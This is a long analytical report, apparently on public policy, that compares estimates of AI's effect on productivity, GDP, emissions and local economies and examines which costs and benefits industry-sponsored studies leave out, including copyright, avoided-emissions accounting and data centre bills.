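In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) used a similar approach and estimated 0.4 to 0.9 points. By 2025 the top of the OECD range had reached 1.3. Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's comes from how much of the economy's work the researchers expected AI to do within ten years. Little of it comes from the assumed gain per task, which was 27 per cent for Acemoglu and 30 per cent for the OECD.

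In the newest estimate for Britain, from the IMF, Bellon and colleagues modelled firms that adopt AI for a task when it costs less than the workers who do it now. After ten years, total factor productivity (output from the same amount of labour and equipment) is 1.4 per cent higher, but total output is about 8 per cent higher. Output rises more because firms invest heavily in computing and other equipment once AI makes it worthwhile. Cautious and enthusiastic writers could therefore quote very different numbers for the same scenario without being wrong, although the 8 per cent does not subtract the cost of the investment.

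That scenario is generous because Bellon and colleagues assume that Britain has already dealt with its planning delays, energy costs and shortage of finance for growing firms. They also say in their summary that clearer regulation and more AI skills could increase the output gain by two thirds. Their separate estimates for the two policies add up to 63 per cent after five years but only 42 per cent after ten, so the two-thirds figure appears to be for five years.

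Expressing the estimates in the same units makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Percentage points added to yearly growth | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | About 0.1 | About 1% after ten years |
| Oliver Wyman, UK | 0.1–0.5 | 2–5% of GDP in five to ten years |
| BCG, UK | 0.3–0.8 | 3–8% after ten years |
| Bellon and colleagues, UK | About 0.8 | 8% of output after ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, UK | 0.4–1.3 | 4–13.5% after ten years |
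| Public First for Google, UK | About 1.9 | About 14% in 2030, seven years on |

The last row assumes that the £400 billion comes on top of ordinary growth. Even without that assumption, the range is wide enough to matter for public spending. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) calculates that productivity growth half a point above forecast could reduce government borrowing by £50 billion, while growth half a point below could raise it by £40 billion. Half a point is also the gap between BCG's lowest and highest scenarios. A year earlier, the OBR said that AI could lift productivity growth by as much as 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

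### What if AI keeps improving?

Several of these estimates leave out future improvements in AI. Filippucci and colleagues took their list of exposed tasks from ratings of language models as of 2023. DSIT carried the results forward and notes that "no significant uplift in AI capabilities is assumed". Its figures therefore describe British firms in 2034 using 2023 models with better software around them. BCG counts only current capabilities, and its estimate for software development misses some of these because its evidence comes from completed projects. BCG says that firms have yet to realise the full gains from "the rapid advances since the start of 2026".

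This can make an estimate much too low, because better AI can do more tasks and save more time on each, and the formula multiplies the two. Suppose that by 2030 AI can help with 50 per cent more tasks than the OECD economists assumed, and raises productivity on each by 45 per cent instead of 30. The gain is then 2.25 times as large (1.5 × 1.5), and DSIT's £117 billion becomes about £260 billion, even if the number of firms using AI stays the same.

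Improvement on that scale is plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. It also cites evidence that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and gives AI's role in resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as an example of how AI speeds up research. Bellon and colleagues warn that current estimates could prove conservative because AI that helps invent new technologies could raise growth in ways that a list of today's tasks does not include. In the studies they reviewed, the estimated gain in total factor productivity over a decade ranges from below 1 per cent to 35 per cent.

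So far, though, more capable models have not changed national statistics much. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on American productivity growth appeared to be small as of mid-2026, and that the recent pickup in growth probably had causes that predate generative AI. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The researchers still expect large and lasting effects. There is some reason to agree, because with earlier technologies firms often took years to reorganise their work before productivity rose. An estimate that leaves out better models may therefore be too low for the 2030s and still too high for the next few years.

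## Which costs and losses are left out of the economic studies?

The economic studies mostly leave out what firms would spend on adopting AI, what other firms would lose, and how much of the profit would go abroad. They often mention displaced workers but seldom subtract those workers' losses from the total. They also leave out some large benefits, so a complete total could be higher or lower than the published one.

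Four studies illustrate this. Public First wrote two of them, one for Google in 2023 and one for Microsoft. Google also paid for the third, Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024), which estimates that generative AI could add €1.2–1.4 trillion, or 8 per cent, to the EU's annual GDP in ten years. The fourth is *The adoption decade* (2026), which the CBI, a British business lobby group, published with Oliver Wyman. It takes its range of 2 to 5 per cent of UK GDP from other people's forecasts, excluding those from bodies that "may have a natural bias", although its own taskforce included Accenture, which sells AI services.

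The table below gives this report's interpretation of the four headline figures and the methods behind them. An item is "counted" if it changes the headline figure, "mentioned" if it appears only in the text, and "omitted" if the published calculation has no step for it, even if another chapter touches on it.

| | Public First for Google | Public First for Microsoft | Implement Consulting Group for Google | CBI and Oliver Wyman |
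|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers and retraining | Mentioned: advice on training only | Mentioned: fears of unemployment "overstated" | Counted, except the cost of retraining | Mentioned: advice on retraining |
| Cost of adoption | Omitted | Mentioned: counted only in a separate estimate | Mentioned: need for skills, data and computing power | Mentioned: need for investment |
| Losses to rival firms and other sectors | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned: effect of firms closing not included |
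| Profits that leave the country | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned: reliance on foreign AI | Mentioned: most go to US companies |
| Service quality | Mentioned as a gain | Mentioned as a gain and as a barrier to adoption | Mentioned as a gain | Mentioned as a gain |
| Misuse or accidents | Mentioned as harms that AI reduces | Mentioned: unreliability as a barrier to adoption | Mentioned: advice on rules and security | Mentioned, but the forecast assumes none |

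### Displaced workers

Only Implement Consulting Group subtracts anything for displaced workers. It estimates that 7 per cent of the EU's 205 million jobs, or about 14 million, are so exposed to AI that the people in them might have to find new work. It expects AI to make most other workers more productive, adding €1,000–1,100 billion a year. The 14 million would produce something else while AI does their old work, adding €300–350 billion. Implement subtracts up to €50–100 billion because their new jobs would be slightly less productive than their old ones.

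The economy gains the €300–350 billion only if these people find work. In Implement's less successful scenario, few of them do, and other workers make little use of the time they save. The total gain then drops from 8 per cent of GDP to 5. The difference is nearly €500 billion a year, about five times the largest deduction in the main estimate.

There is some reason to expect that most of the 14 million would find work. Implement calculates that even if they all had to change jobs within ten years, they would account for only 10 to 20 per cent of the job changes it expects over that time. But Implement assumes in its main estimate that total employment stays the same, so the estimate can't show whether AI will cause unemployment.

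Public First's report for Microsoft went further and called concern about unemployment "overstated", because AI could automate most of the tasks in very few occupations. But an occupation can shrink without disappearing. If poor re-employment reduced the UK gain by the same proportion as Implement's, the UK gain would fall from £550 billion to about £340 billion.

Retraining is a smaller cost. Assuming €10,000 per person, a figure chosen only for illustration, retraining all 14 million people would cost about €14 billion a year over a decade, or roughly 1 per cent of the yearly gain that Implement forecasts.

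### The cost of adoption

In the solicitors' office, each person who uses AI saves six hours a week. At £25 an hour and 46 weeks a year, that time is worth £6,900. Suppose the software costs £300 a year, training takes 16 hours, and checking the AI's drafts takes an hour a week. These costs total £1,850, so the firm gains £5,050 per person in the first year, 27 per cent less than £6,900.

Public First lists no step for deducting such costs in its method for the £550 billion, but it deducts them elsewhere in the report. Its estimate that AI could save the NHS £500 million by detecting cancer earlier is net of the cost of setting up the technology. Public First also estimates that every extra £1 companies spend on digital technology and skills, including AI, could add £5 to the economy. If that ratio held for the £550 billion, companies would have to spend £110 billion to get it.

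GDP includes what firms invest in software and equipment, so subtracting the £110 billion from it would not be quite right. Such spending can raise GDP in the year it happens, but it uses money and labour that people could have used for something else, so living standards rise by less than GDP does.

The firms that gain most from AI are also likely to have the highest costs. According to the CBI and Oliver Wyman, the firms with the best returns redesign their workflows, invest in data and build their staff's skills. An estimate of net gains will be too high if it applies these firms' results to the whole economy but subtracts only the price of a chatbot subscription.

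### Losses to other firms and profits that go abroad

Customers that one firm wins from another add nothing to the national total. Counting them as gains distorts Google's £118 billion figure more than the £400 billion figure, which is based on hours saved across the economy and so doesn't include them.

That count leaves out what happens when a firm or a whole sector shrinks. Its equipment may become worthless, and its staff may have skills that no other employer needs. New firms could offset some of these losses. The CBI and Oliver Wyman list wage changes and the opening and closing of firms among the effects missing from the forecasts they reviewed, and warn that these could make a material difference.

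Where AI suppliers are based also affects the total. A British firm's payment to an AI company abroad counts as an import and reduces UK GDP. If the AI company sells through a British subsidiary, the subsidiary's profit stays in GDP but goes to the foreign owner, which reduces national income instead. Firms headquartered outside the UK earned 52 per cent of the UK AI sector's revenue in 2024, according to the UK government's impact assessment *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

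While AI is cheap, this deduction is small for the firms that use it. If the solicitors' £300 goes to an American company, Britain keeps 96 per cent of the £6,900. If the supplier later raises its price to £3,000, Britain keeps only 57 per cent. The deduction depends largely on how much suppliers compete.

The CBI and Oliver Wyman say that most of the growth from supplying AI currently goes to the United States. In their lowest scenario, Europe imports most of the hardware and the profits go abroad, so investment in AI infrastructure and services adds at most 0.1 percentage points to Europe's yearly growth. In their middle scenario, local companies do more of the construction, hosting and services, and the gain is 0.1 to 0.5 points. Total investment is also higher in the middle scenario, so the location of profits explains only part of the gap. Neither estimate accounts for the harm data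 centres do to their neighbours or the climate.

### Quality, misuse and accidents

A calculation based on saved time assumes that the work is as good as before. The true gain is smaller if AI makes the work worse, and larger if AI improves it. Public First gives a promising example from NHS Grampian in Scotland, where an AI system called Mia analysed more than 220,000 mammogram images. It identified 271 cancers, compared with the 261 that one radiologist would have found, and a further 47 that two specialists would have missed. This improvement would barely show up in GDP. But Public First doesn't give the number of false alarms, which bring healthy women back for more tests.

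Elsewhere in the same report, poor quality appears only as a barrier to adoption. In Public First's poll of business leaders, 73 per cent thought concerns about the quality of AI's output would be an important barrier, and 72 per cent said the same of unreliability. Public First expects these concerns to fade as the technology matures, and it may well be right. But in its model, bad output can only slow adoption, and AI's mistakes cost a firm nothing once it has adopted the technology.

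Public First's 2023 report for Google similarly treats cyber attacks as a cost that AI reduces. Public First combined survey data on the frequency and cost of attacks with IBM's figures for how much AI security tools save, and concluded that AI and better training could prevent over £2 billion in business losses. The report acknowledges that criminals use new technology too, but its method does not account for this.

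If AI reduces the losses from a typical attack by 20 per cent but helps criminals carry out 30 per cent more attacks, total losses rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The extra attacks would make AI security software more valuable to a company deciding whether to buy it, but for a government assessing AI's overall effect on crime, they would turn a net benefit into a net loss.

The CBI and Oliver Wyman state that their synthesis "assumes no negative shocks" because they believe industry and government can mitigate the risks. If so, the calculation should include the cost of mitigation, such as paying auditors, regulators and security staff. Catastrophic risks are harder to include because there are no past cases to base estimates on.

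### Benefits that the totals miss

Some omissions make the totals too low. Implement Consulting Group counts only generative AI, and cites studies that put this at about a third of AI's total effect. If those studies are right, Implement leaves out about twice as much as it counts. The CBI and Oliver Wyman expect a significant share of longer-term growth to come from new products, services and markets, which are hard to quantify and largely missing from their estimate of 2 to 5 per cent. Faster science would add to that growth.

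GDP also misses much of what consumers gain. Public First asked people how much they would need to be paid to go back to the technology of the mid-1990s, and the average answer was over £200 a month. For 54 million adults, that is about £130 billion a year. Nobody yet knows how much people would need to be paid to give up AI in twenty years' time, but it could be a large sum.

The same report estimates that driverless cars could add £13 billion to the economy, assuming people would work for half of the travel time they get back. Public First also says that these cars could prevent around 90 per cent of Britain's 1,500 or so road deaths a year. The £13 billion doesn't include the lives saved, which would be worth another £2.7 billion a year at an assumed £2 million each. Adding only the missing costs to these studies would therefore bias them in the other direction.

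### The dispute over copyright and AI training

The most heated argument about omissions is over copyright. Developers train AI models on huge numbers of texts and images, many of them copyrighted. Copying works in bulk so that software can analyse them is called text and data mining. A UK copyright exception allows this without permission for non-commercial research, and AI companies want a similar one for commercial use.

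Three studies support the case for loosening UK copyright law. Public First wrote one for Microsoft, the consultancy Europe Economics wrote one for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, and the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wrote the third. In March 2026 the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum published a review of all three. According to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026), the review found that none of them showed a net gain for the UK. The studies did not estimate losses to the creative industries, and they ignored the growing market in which AI companies pay for content. They also treated copyright as the main obstacle to AI growth, although shortages of skills, computing power, energy and land might matter more.

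The review also has interested sponsors. The News Media Association commissioned it with the Publishers Association and Publishers' Licensing Services, whose members could lose licence fees. In their press release, they warn of "catastrophic consequences" for the creative and media sectors but don't estimate them. They also say the creative industries contribute around £146 billion in gross value added. However, £62 billion of that comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers, so the publishers' figure for what is at risk includes some of the companies that might gain.

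Matthew Sinclair, a senior director at the trade body CCIA, replied the same day in *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026). He argued that the three studies estimate specific effects and were never presented as complete assessments. Oliver & Ohlbaum used the Green Book as a standard, but it is guidance for governments on how to assess a whole proposal, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect the same of everyone who submits evidence.

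Sinclair also denied that the studies ignore other obstacles. Public First and Europe Economics start from current activity, which already reflects obstacles such as energy costs. That answer is fair for current activity but less convincing for future growth, because a company that can't get an electricity connection won't build a data centre, however permissive copyright law is. The Centre for British Progress assumes the other obstacles are gone, so its result is best read as an upper limit.

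The evidence that copyright holds firms back is also weaker than the studies suggest. In the Europe Economics survey, 66 per cent of respondents said that projects would have to move abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and the UK did not, but the respondents work in businesses that would benefit from a copyright exception. The UK government cites Public First's finding that 19 per cent of UK firms do some text and data mining, and that 39 per cent of those see legal risks as a barrier to using more AI. Those firms make up about 7 per cent of all UK firms, and some may have had legal risks other than copyright in mind. In official survey data, only around 1 per cent of businesses said that copyright-related risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. The two surveys asked different questions, and a few firms could still account for a lot of investment, but copyright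 looks like a minor obstacle for most businesses.

Sinclair pointed out that every licensing deal in the review involves at least one American organisation. American courts have ruled several times that AI training is fair use, so a licensing market can evidently exist alongside permissive rules. This is a good argument that a copyright exception would not end licensing. But American involvement also makes any lost fees more costly to Britain. Suppose British publishers lose £100 million in fees, of which British AI companies would have paid £30 million and American ones £70 million. The £30 million is a transfer within Britain, so the national loss is £70 million. The UK government expects foreign firms to capture most of any lost fees. It counts about 14 major deals with UK-owned content providers in 2024, all paid for by four American companies. It adds that an exception might change little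 if developers can keep training abroad without paying.

The government published this assessment eight days after the review. It gave no monetary totals for any of its four options, because the evidence was changing too quickly. The government had dropped its earlier preference for an exception that copyright owners could opt out of, as the lawyers Berry and Huang explain in a note for the law firm Linklaters. Researchers at Cambridge had argued against that exception a year earlier in the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries* (2025), partly because it could harm people starting creative careers.

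Economic studies can model both the incentive to create new works and the benefits of AI. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) weighs the two in a formal model of the effects on welfare. It favours statutory licensing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*. Under statutory licensing, the law lets developers use works without asking each owner but requires them to pay.

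### Does a study of benefits have to count the costs?

Sinclair's defence is correct as a general rule. In the town with the ferry, an engineer could work out how many minutes the new bridge saves without looking at the ferry's accounts, and the council could combine that with other evidence. Europe Economics' main result is of this kind. It found that investment in AI-related text and data mining would be 17 to 38 per cent lower without an exception, which is clearly not an estimate of the effect on the whole economy.

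The defence is much weaker for a headline about GDP. GDP is a total for the whole economy, so it reflects a fall in any one sector's output. Anyone who says that AI will raise GDP by £550 billion is making a claim about the net change, whether or not they have calculated it. A study that makes such a claim should therefore account for displaced workers who produce nothing, payments to foreign suppliers and shrinking sectors. It can leave out stress, privacy and lives saved without being wrong about GDP. Public First therefore needed to include the creative industries' losses in its copyright study for Microsoft, because the result, as CCIA describes it, is a 43 per cent loss in AI's contribution to GDP "across the total economy".

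Press releases can also present a partial estimate as a complete one. Microsoft announced that the UK "could make more than half a trillion pounds in the next decade", and "make" normally refers to a gain after costs. Implement Consulting Group is more careful in its notes, where it calls the 8 per cent a "gross contribution" and warns that existing growth forecasts may already include some of it. Brittin (2024), Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described it in *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive* as adding "8% in ten years" to GDP. Jackson (2024), in the TechRepublic news story *Google*, then called it "the equivalent of 8% of growth a year", which would more than double the EU economy in a decade. Neither Google nor Implement made that mistake, but the qualification in Implement's notes did not prevent it.

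Someone else also has to supply what partial studies leave out. Implement Consulting Group (2025) combined several of its Google-commissioned studies into a paper for a meeting of ministers from the D9+, a group of digitally advanced EU countries, and named Google as the sponsor. The ministers could use the paper sensibly if their officials had also estimated the costs. Publishers can afford to hire a consultancy to make their case, as they did in Britain. Freelance illustrators and clerks who may lose their jobs usually can't, so their losses are most likely to be missing from the evidence ministers consider.

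## What do studies of AI's environmental and local effects leave out?

AI companies also publish estimates of how much pollution their technology could prevent. The best-known estimate, from BCG, is that AI could help cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, or 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes a year. Google has repeated it in reports, in the press and in advice to the European Union. Such estimates often don't account for the cuts that would have happened without AI, the contribution of other people and equipment, or the extra consumption that follows when AI makes something cheaper. Estimates of how data centres benefit the places that host them can have similar flaws.

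### Where the 5 to 10 per cent comes from

The figure comes from a 2021 BCG article for business readers, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*. In it, Degot, Duranton and colleagues wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. They applied those percentages to the world's total of about 53 gigatonnes to show what would happen "if AI were applied to all emissions". They don't say how many clients this experience covers or how BCG measured the reductions, and they give no date for them. The year 2030 appears in the article's next sentence, but only for a different estimate about revenue and cost savings.

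Degot and colleagues describe two clients, neither of which cut its emissions by as much as 5 per cent. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3 per cent, or about 230,000 tonnes a year, by using AI to control production. BCG points out that this company was already efficient and had made only some of the planned changes, and calculates that the steel industry could cut emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. An oil and gas company cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5 per cent, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes. These figures imply that its total emissions were only about 350,000 tonnes, which is very low for what BCG calls a major European company, so the percentage probably covers only part of its operations.

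Other clients may have done better, but applying their results to the whole world is a large extrapolation. Degot and colleagues acknowledge that large companies are especially well placed to benefit because they have huge data sets. The 53 gigatonnes also include emissions from cattle, cleared forests and household boilers, whose owners mostly lack such data and don't have consultants.

In 2022 BCG still presented the percentages as results for individual organisations. SwissCognitive's repost of a BCG article, *The Power of A.I. to Help Mitigate and Manage Climate Change* (2022), gives them as a share of "an organization's carbon footprint" and the gigatonnes as the effect "if scaled globally".

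The 2030 date first appeared in November 2023, when *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023) cited the 2021 article as a "study" which estimated that proven uses of AI could reduce emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. In *How AI Can Speed Up Climate Action*, BCG describes the 2023 report as "commissioned by and co-authored with Google". A month later, executives from BCG and Google wrote in Fortune (2023) that "research shows" the same thing, and that the cut would equal the EU's total annual emissions. That can't be true across the whole range, because a 10 per cent cut is twice as large as a 5 per cent cut.

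Google repeated the figure in its 2024 Environmental Report, according to CSR Egypt's *Google report*. The magazine PC Gamer, in *Google's dumb AI answers increased its greenhouse gas emissions by nearly 50%*, reported it alongside the five-year rise in Google's own emissions. In March 2025, Google brought the figure to European policymakers in *The AI Opportunity for Europe’s Climate Goals* (2025), which opens its summary with it. That report attributes the figure to more than one study ("studies estimate"), although the link in its introduction leads to the 2021 BCG article. One news report, heise online's *Climate neutrality in the EU*, credited the whole reduction to generative AI, which Google had not done.

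Dannouni and colleagues also cited a study by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, which estimated that using AI in four sectors could cut global emissions by 4 per cent, just below BCG's range. They also cited a survey by Capgemini, another consultancy, in which companies that had used AI for climate purposes reported cuts of 11.3 to 14.3 per cent, depending on the sector. Those companies judged their own results, and firms whose AI projects failed had less reason to describe themselves as users.

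The 5 to 10 per cent is also a gross estimate, because Dannouni and colleagues don't subtract anything for the electricity that AI uses. They discuss that electricity in a chapter on risks, where they say that robust forecasts of it "remain elusive". They also leave out possible breakthroughs such as new battery materials or nuclear fusion, which could make the true figure much larger.

### How avoided emissions are calculated

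Avoided emissions are emissions that a product is said to prevent elsewhere, measured against an assumed world without it. For example, Google's *Accelerating climate action with AI* estimates that fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps prevented more than 2.4 million tonnes of emissions in about two years. Nobody can observe the routes that those drivers would otherwise have taken, so the estimate depends on a model of them. In general, the calculation is:

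avoided emissions = emissions without the product − emissions with the product

Much depends on the first term, as an invented example shows. A delivery company's vans emitted 10,000 tonnes last year. The company then buys AI software that plans shorter routes, and its fuel use per delivery falls by 10 per cent. The software company announces that its product avoids 1,000 tonnes of emissions a year.

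However, the delivery company was already replacing a fifth of its vans with electric ones, which would have brought emissions down to 8,000 tonnes if the new vans ran on clean electricity. It also trained its drivers to brake and accelerate more gently, which accounts for half of the fuel saving. Shorter routes also save drivers' time, so the company lowers its prices and customers order 3 per cent more deliveries.

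| What the calculation takes into account | Tonnes without the software | Tonnes with the software | Avoided emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's emissions as the baseline | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Electric vans that were coming anyway | 8,000 | 7,200 | 800 |
| Driver training | 7,600 | 7,200 | 400 |
| 3 per cent more deliveries | 7,600 | 7,416 | 184 |

The software still helps, but by less than a fifth of the announced amount. With 6 per cent more deliveries, emissions would be 7,632 tonnes, slightly more than without the software. Economists call this extra demand a rebound effect. The company's figures can overstate its effect on total emissions, because some of the new deliveries may replace customers' own car journeys or deliveries by a rival's vans. To find out, an analyst would have to count emissions outside the company too.

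One dispute over the share of emissions cuts credited to AI concerns Google's Solar API, which uses AI to estimate from images how much solar power a roof could produce. Google said in its 2025 environmental report that the tool would "help enable partners" to reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes, around 6,000 times the emissions from running it. *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi, draws on the report's footnotes to show that this figure includes all the emissions the solar panels avoid by producing clean electricity, and that Google did not estimate how many of those panels people would have installed without the tool.

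The tool could still be well worth having. If only 1 per cent of the panels exist because of it, it avoids 60,000 tonnes, which is 60 times the 1,000 tonnes from running it but a hundredth of the figure in Google's report. The company's total for five AI products in 2024 was 26 million tonnes, according to Global Warming is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026), so how Google credits products like this one also affects that total.

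### An audit of 154 climate claims

Joshi mainly wanted to check the evidence behind claims that AI reduces emissions. He chose eight prominent sources: four from Microsoft, one from Google, two chapters of a report by the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), and a research article by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. In September and October 2025 he collected 154 claims from them. He sorted each by the kind of AI involved and the strongest evidence cited for it.

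Only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic research, while 36 per cent cited nothing. Another 29 per cent cited corporate publications, and the remaining 8 per cent cited news media, other institutions or unpublished papers. The IEA chapters also have weak references. They cite a construction company's website for the claim that AI can prevent up to half of material waste, but Joshi found no primary evidence there.

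He also found that 150 of the 154 claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as systems that forecast wind or recognise objects in images. The other four, all from a 2023 Microsoft publication, concerned consumer generative AI like ChatGPT or Copilot. Joshi cites scenarios by the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. Grid operators can use wind forecasts whether or not anyone builds video generators, so the benefits of traditional AI don't justify the emissions of generative AI.

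Joshi picked the audit's sources for their prominence, so the percentages may not hold for other publications, and he doesn't report that anyone else checked his coding. His "traditional" category includes 17 claims where the type of AI was unclear, as well as generative systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate science reports. He also set aside the mathematical models behind the largest global estimates. The audit therefore can't support his conclusion that the idea of a net climate benefit "lacks any credible basis", although it shows that many of the examples used to promote the idea are poorly documented.

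The environmental groups that paid for the work had an interest as well. One of them, Stand.earth, announced it in *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), whose headline calls 74 per cent of "industry's claims" unproven. That figure covers every claim that didn't cite published academic research, including claims by the IEA. A company may have measured a reduction accurately without citing a paper, so "unproven" is stronger than what Joshi found.

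### How the companies responded

When The Guardian reported the audit, Google defended its estimates, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond, according to a copy of the story, e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. Google's publications contain a fuller defence. The report with BCG calls the 5 to 10 per cent a potential, and says that reaching it would require all organisations to "fully embrace AI" in their climate work. The solar claim had footnotes, which made Joshi's criticism possible.

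Google has also become more open about its rising emissions. Holmberg (2026) reported in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* that Google's emissions rose by 16 per cent in 2025. Kate Brandt, its chief sustainability officer, said that Google was building AI infrastructure faster than the electricity grid was getting cleaner.

Joshi objects that companies still disclose too little. Google has published the emissions of a single text query but not the total for its AI systems. A figure for one query leaves out how many people use AI and what else they use it for. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Electricity use by AI-focused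 data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025 despite these efficiency gains.

### What the International Energy Agency expects

In *AI and climate change* (2025), the IEA calculated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, equal to 4 per cent of the emissions from burning fuel in 2024. BCG's lowest estimate is nearly twice as large and is for 2030, although it also includes other greenhouse gases.

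A quarter of the potential cut of 1,400 million tonnes would offset the emissions from all data centres' electricity in the IEA's main projection. This is the best argument for a net climate benefit, and it doesn't depend on BCG's figure. But the IEA warned that there was "no momentum" to ensure such wide use, and that the effect could be marginal. Rebound effects could cancel it, for instance if people gave up public transport for driverless cars.

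In 2026 the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save 3 per cent of the energy that the world's final users consume by 2035, if companies overcome obstacles such as a lack of digital skills. In the same assessment, it said that economic growth caused by AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent. The two measures differ slightly, but the percentages are close enough to suggest that growth could use up the entire saving.

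AI companies tend to present these two effects as separate benefits. In the summary of its advice to the EU, Google puts the 5 to 10 per cent emissions cut in the same sentence as Implement Consulting Group's €1.2 trillion of extra output. Producing that output would take energy, and neither estimate accounts for this. The extra energy need not be dirty, and the IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth. But a government that adds the two benefits together will overestimate the total.

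The agency's November 2026 projections are a little higher than its April ones. In its Stated Policies Scenario, data centres could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, compared with 950 in the April projection and 485 in 2025 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Their emissions would rise by 70 per cent by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026), more slowly than their electricity use, because the average unit of electricity gets cleaner. Location makes a large difference. Natural gas would supply around 60 per cent of data centres' electricity in the United States, and renewables would supply around 70 per cent in the EU.

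These figures are also incomplete. The IEA's 2025 estimate covers data centres' electricity use but not their backup generators. Joshi adds the concrete, steel and computer chips that go into building data centres. The IEA is also not entirely separate from the industry, since the reviewers of its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) included someone from Amazon.

### Jobs, taxes and electricity bills near a data centre

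A global or national average can hide what happens to the people who live near a data centre. Dannouni and colleagues say that cooling data centres took less than 0.02 per cent of US water consumption in 2016 and call the overall impact low, though they acknowledge that it can strain local supplies. A town in a dry region deciding whether to approve a data centre needs to know about that local strain, which the national figure doesn't show.

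Economic estimates for a single place depend just as much on scope. Suppose a company builds a data centre in a county. Construction employs 1,500 people for two years, and the finished centre employs 100. Economists estimate the wider effect with a multiplier, which adds jobs at suppliers and in the shops where workers spend their wages. With a multiplier of 4, the centre supports 400 jobs in total once it opens. A study could add the construction jobs and report 1,900, although the builders leave before most of the other jobs begin.

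A national multiplier also overstates the number of jobs in one county. If 200 of the 300 additional jobs are in factories and offices elsewhere, the county has 200 jobs, made up of the other 100 and the 100 direct jobs. If half of those workers would otherwise have had similar work nearby, the net gain is 100 jobs.

The tax revenue a study reports depends on how it treats subsidies. Suppose the centre would normally owe £20 million a year, but the government exempts it from £12 million to attract it. Reporting £20 million would be wrong, because the centre pays only £8 million. If the company would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, the public finances are £8 million a year better off, before the cost of any extra public services. If it would have come anyway, they are £12 million a year worse off than they could have been. The exemption costs £30,000 a year for each of the 400 supported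 jobs, or £120,000 for each of the 100 additional ones.

Data centres can raise or lower electricity bills. One that uses a lot of power steadily can lower them by spreading the fixed cost of the grid over more units of electricity. The IEA compares this to an airline lowering its fares on a route with high and reliable passenger numbers. Where supply is tight, a data centre may require new power stations and cables, and prices may go up. The IEA also warns that data centres often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first, and fill up with servers only gradually.

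In the invented county, the grid costs £50 million a year, and 200,000 households pay for all of it. The data centre requires upgrades that cost another £10 million a year. Everyone pays in proportion to the electricity they use. If the centre uses a quarter of the electricity, as planned, it pays £15 million of the new £60 million total. The households pay £45 million, so each saves £25 a year. If the centre is two-thirds empty and uses only a tenth of the electricity, it pays £6 million. The households then pay £54 million, so each pays £20 a year more than before the centre was built.

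A study that assumes full use will therefore report lower bills, while one that covers only the first few years may report higher ones. The government can remove much of the risk of higher bills by making the data centre pay for the upgrade whether or not it uses the power. The IEA notes that policymakers decide how to divide such costs, and suggests special tariffs as one fair way to do it.

Some American developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by building gas-fired power plants at their data centres. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply would require 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Generating power on site can spare other customers the cost of new cables, but it releases exhaust close to the data centre's neighbours. A study limited to jobs, taxes and bills would include the savings but not the exhaust. It would also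 leave out a possible benefit to the local grid. Data centres are installing large batteries to cope with sudden changes in their power use, and these could help to stabilise the grid if operators have a reason to share them.

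## How should severe but uncertain risks be assessed, and how often are they omitted?

A disaster that has never happened is much harder to quantify than the exhaust from a gas-fired data centre, and the economic studies generally don't try. None of the four headline figures compared earlier includes a deduction for misuse or accidents. The UK government's five equations for the gain in 2030 have no term for them either. Five estimates are too few to show how common the omission is across the field, but it isn't confined to sponsored work.

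### Why a central estimate hides rare disasters

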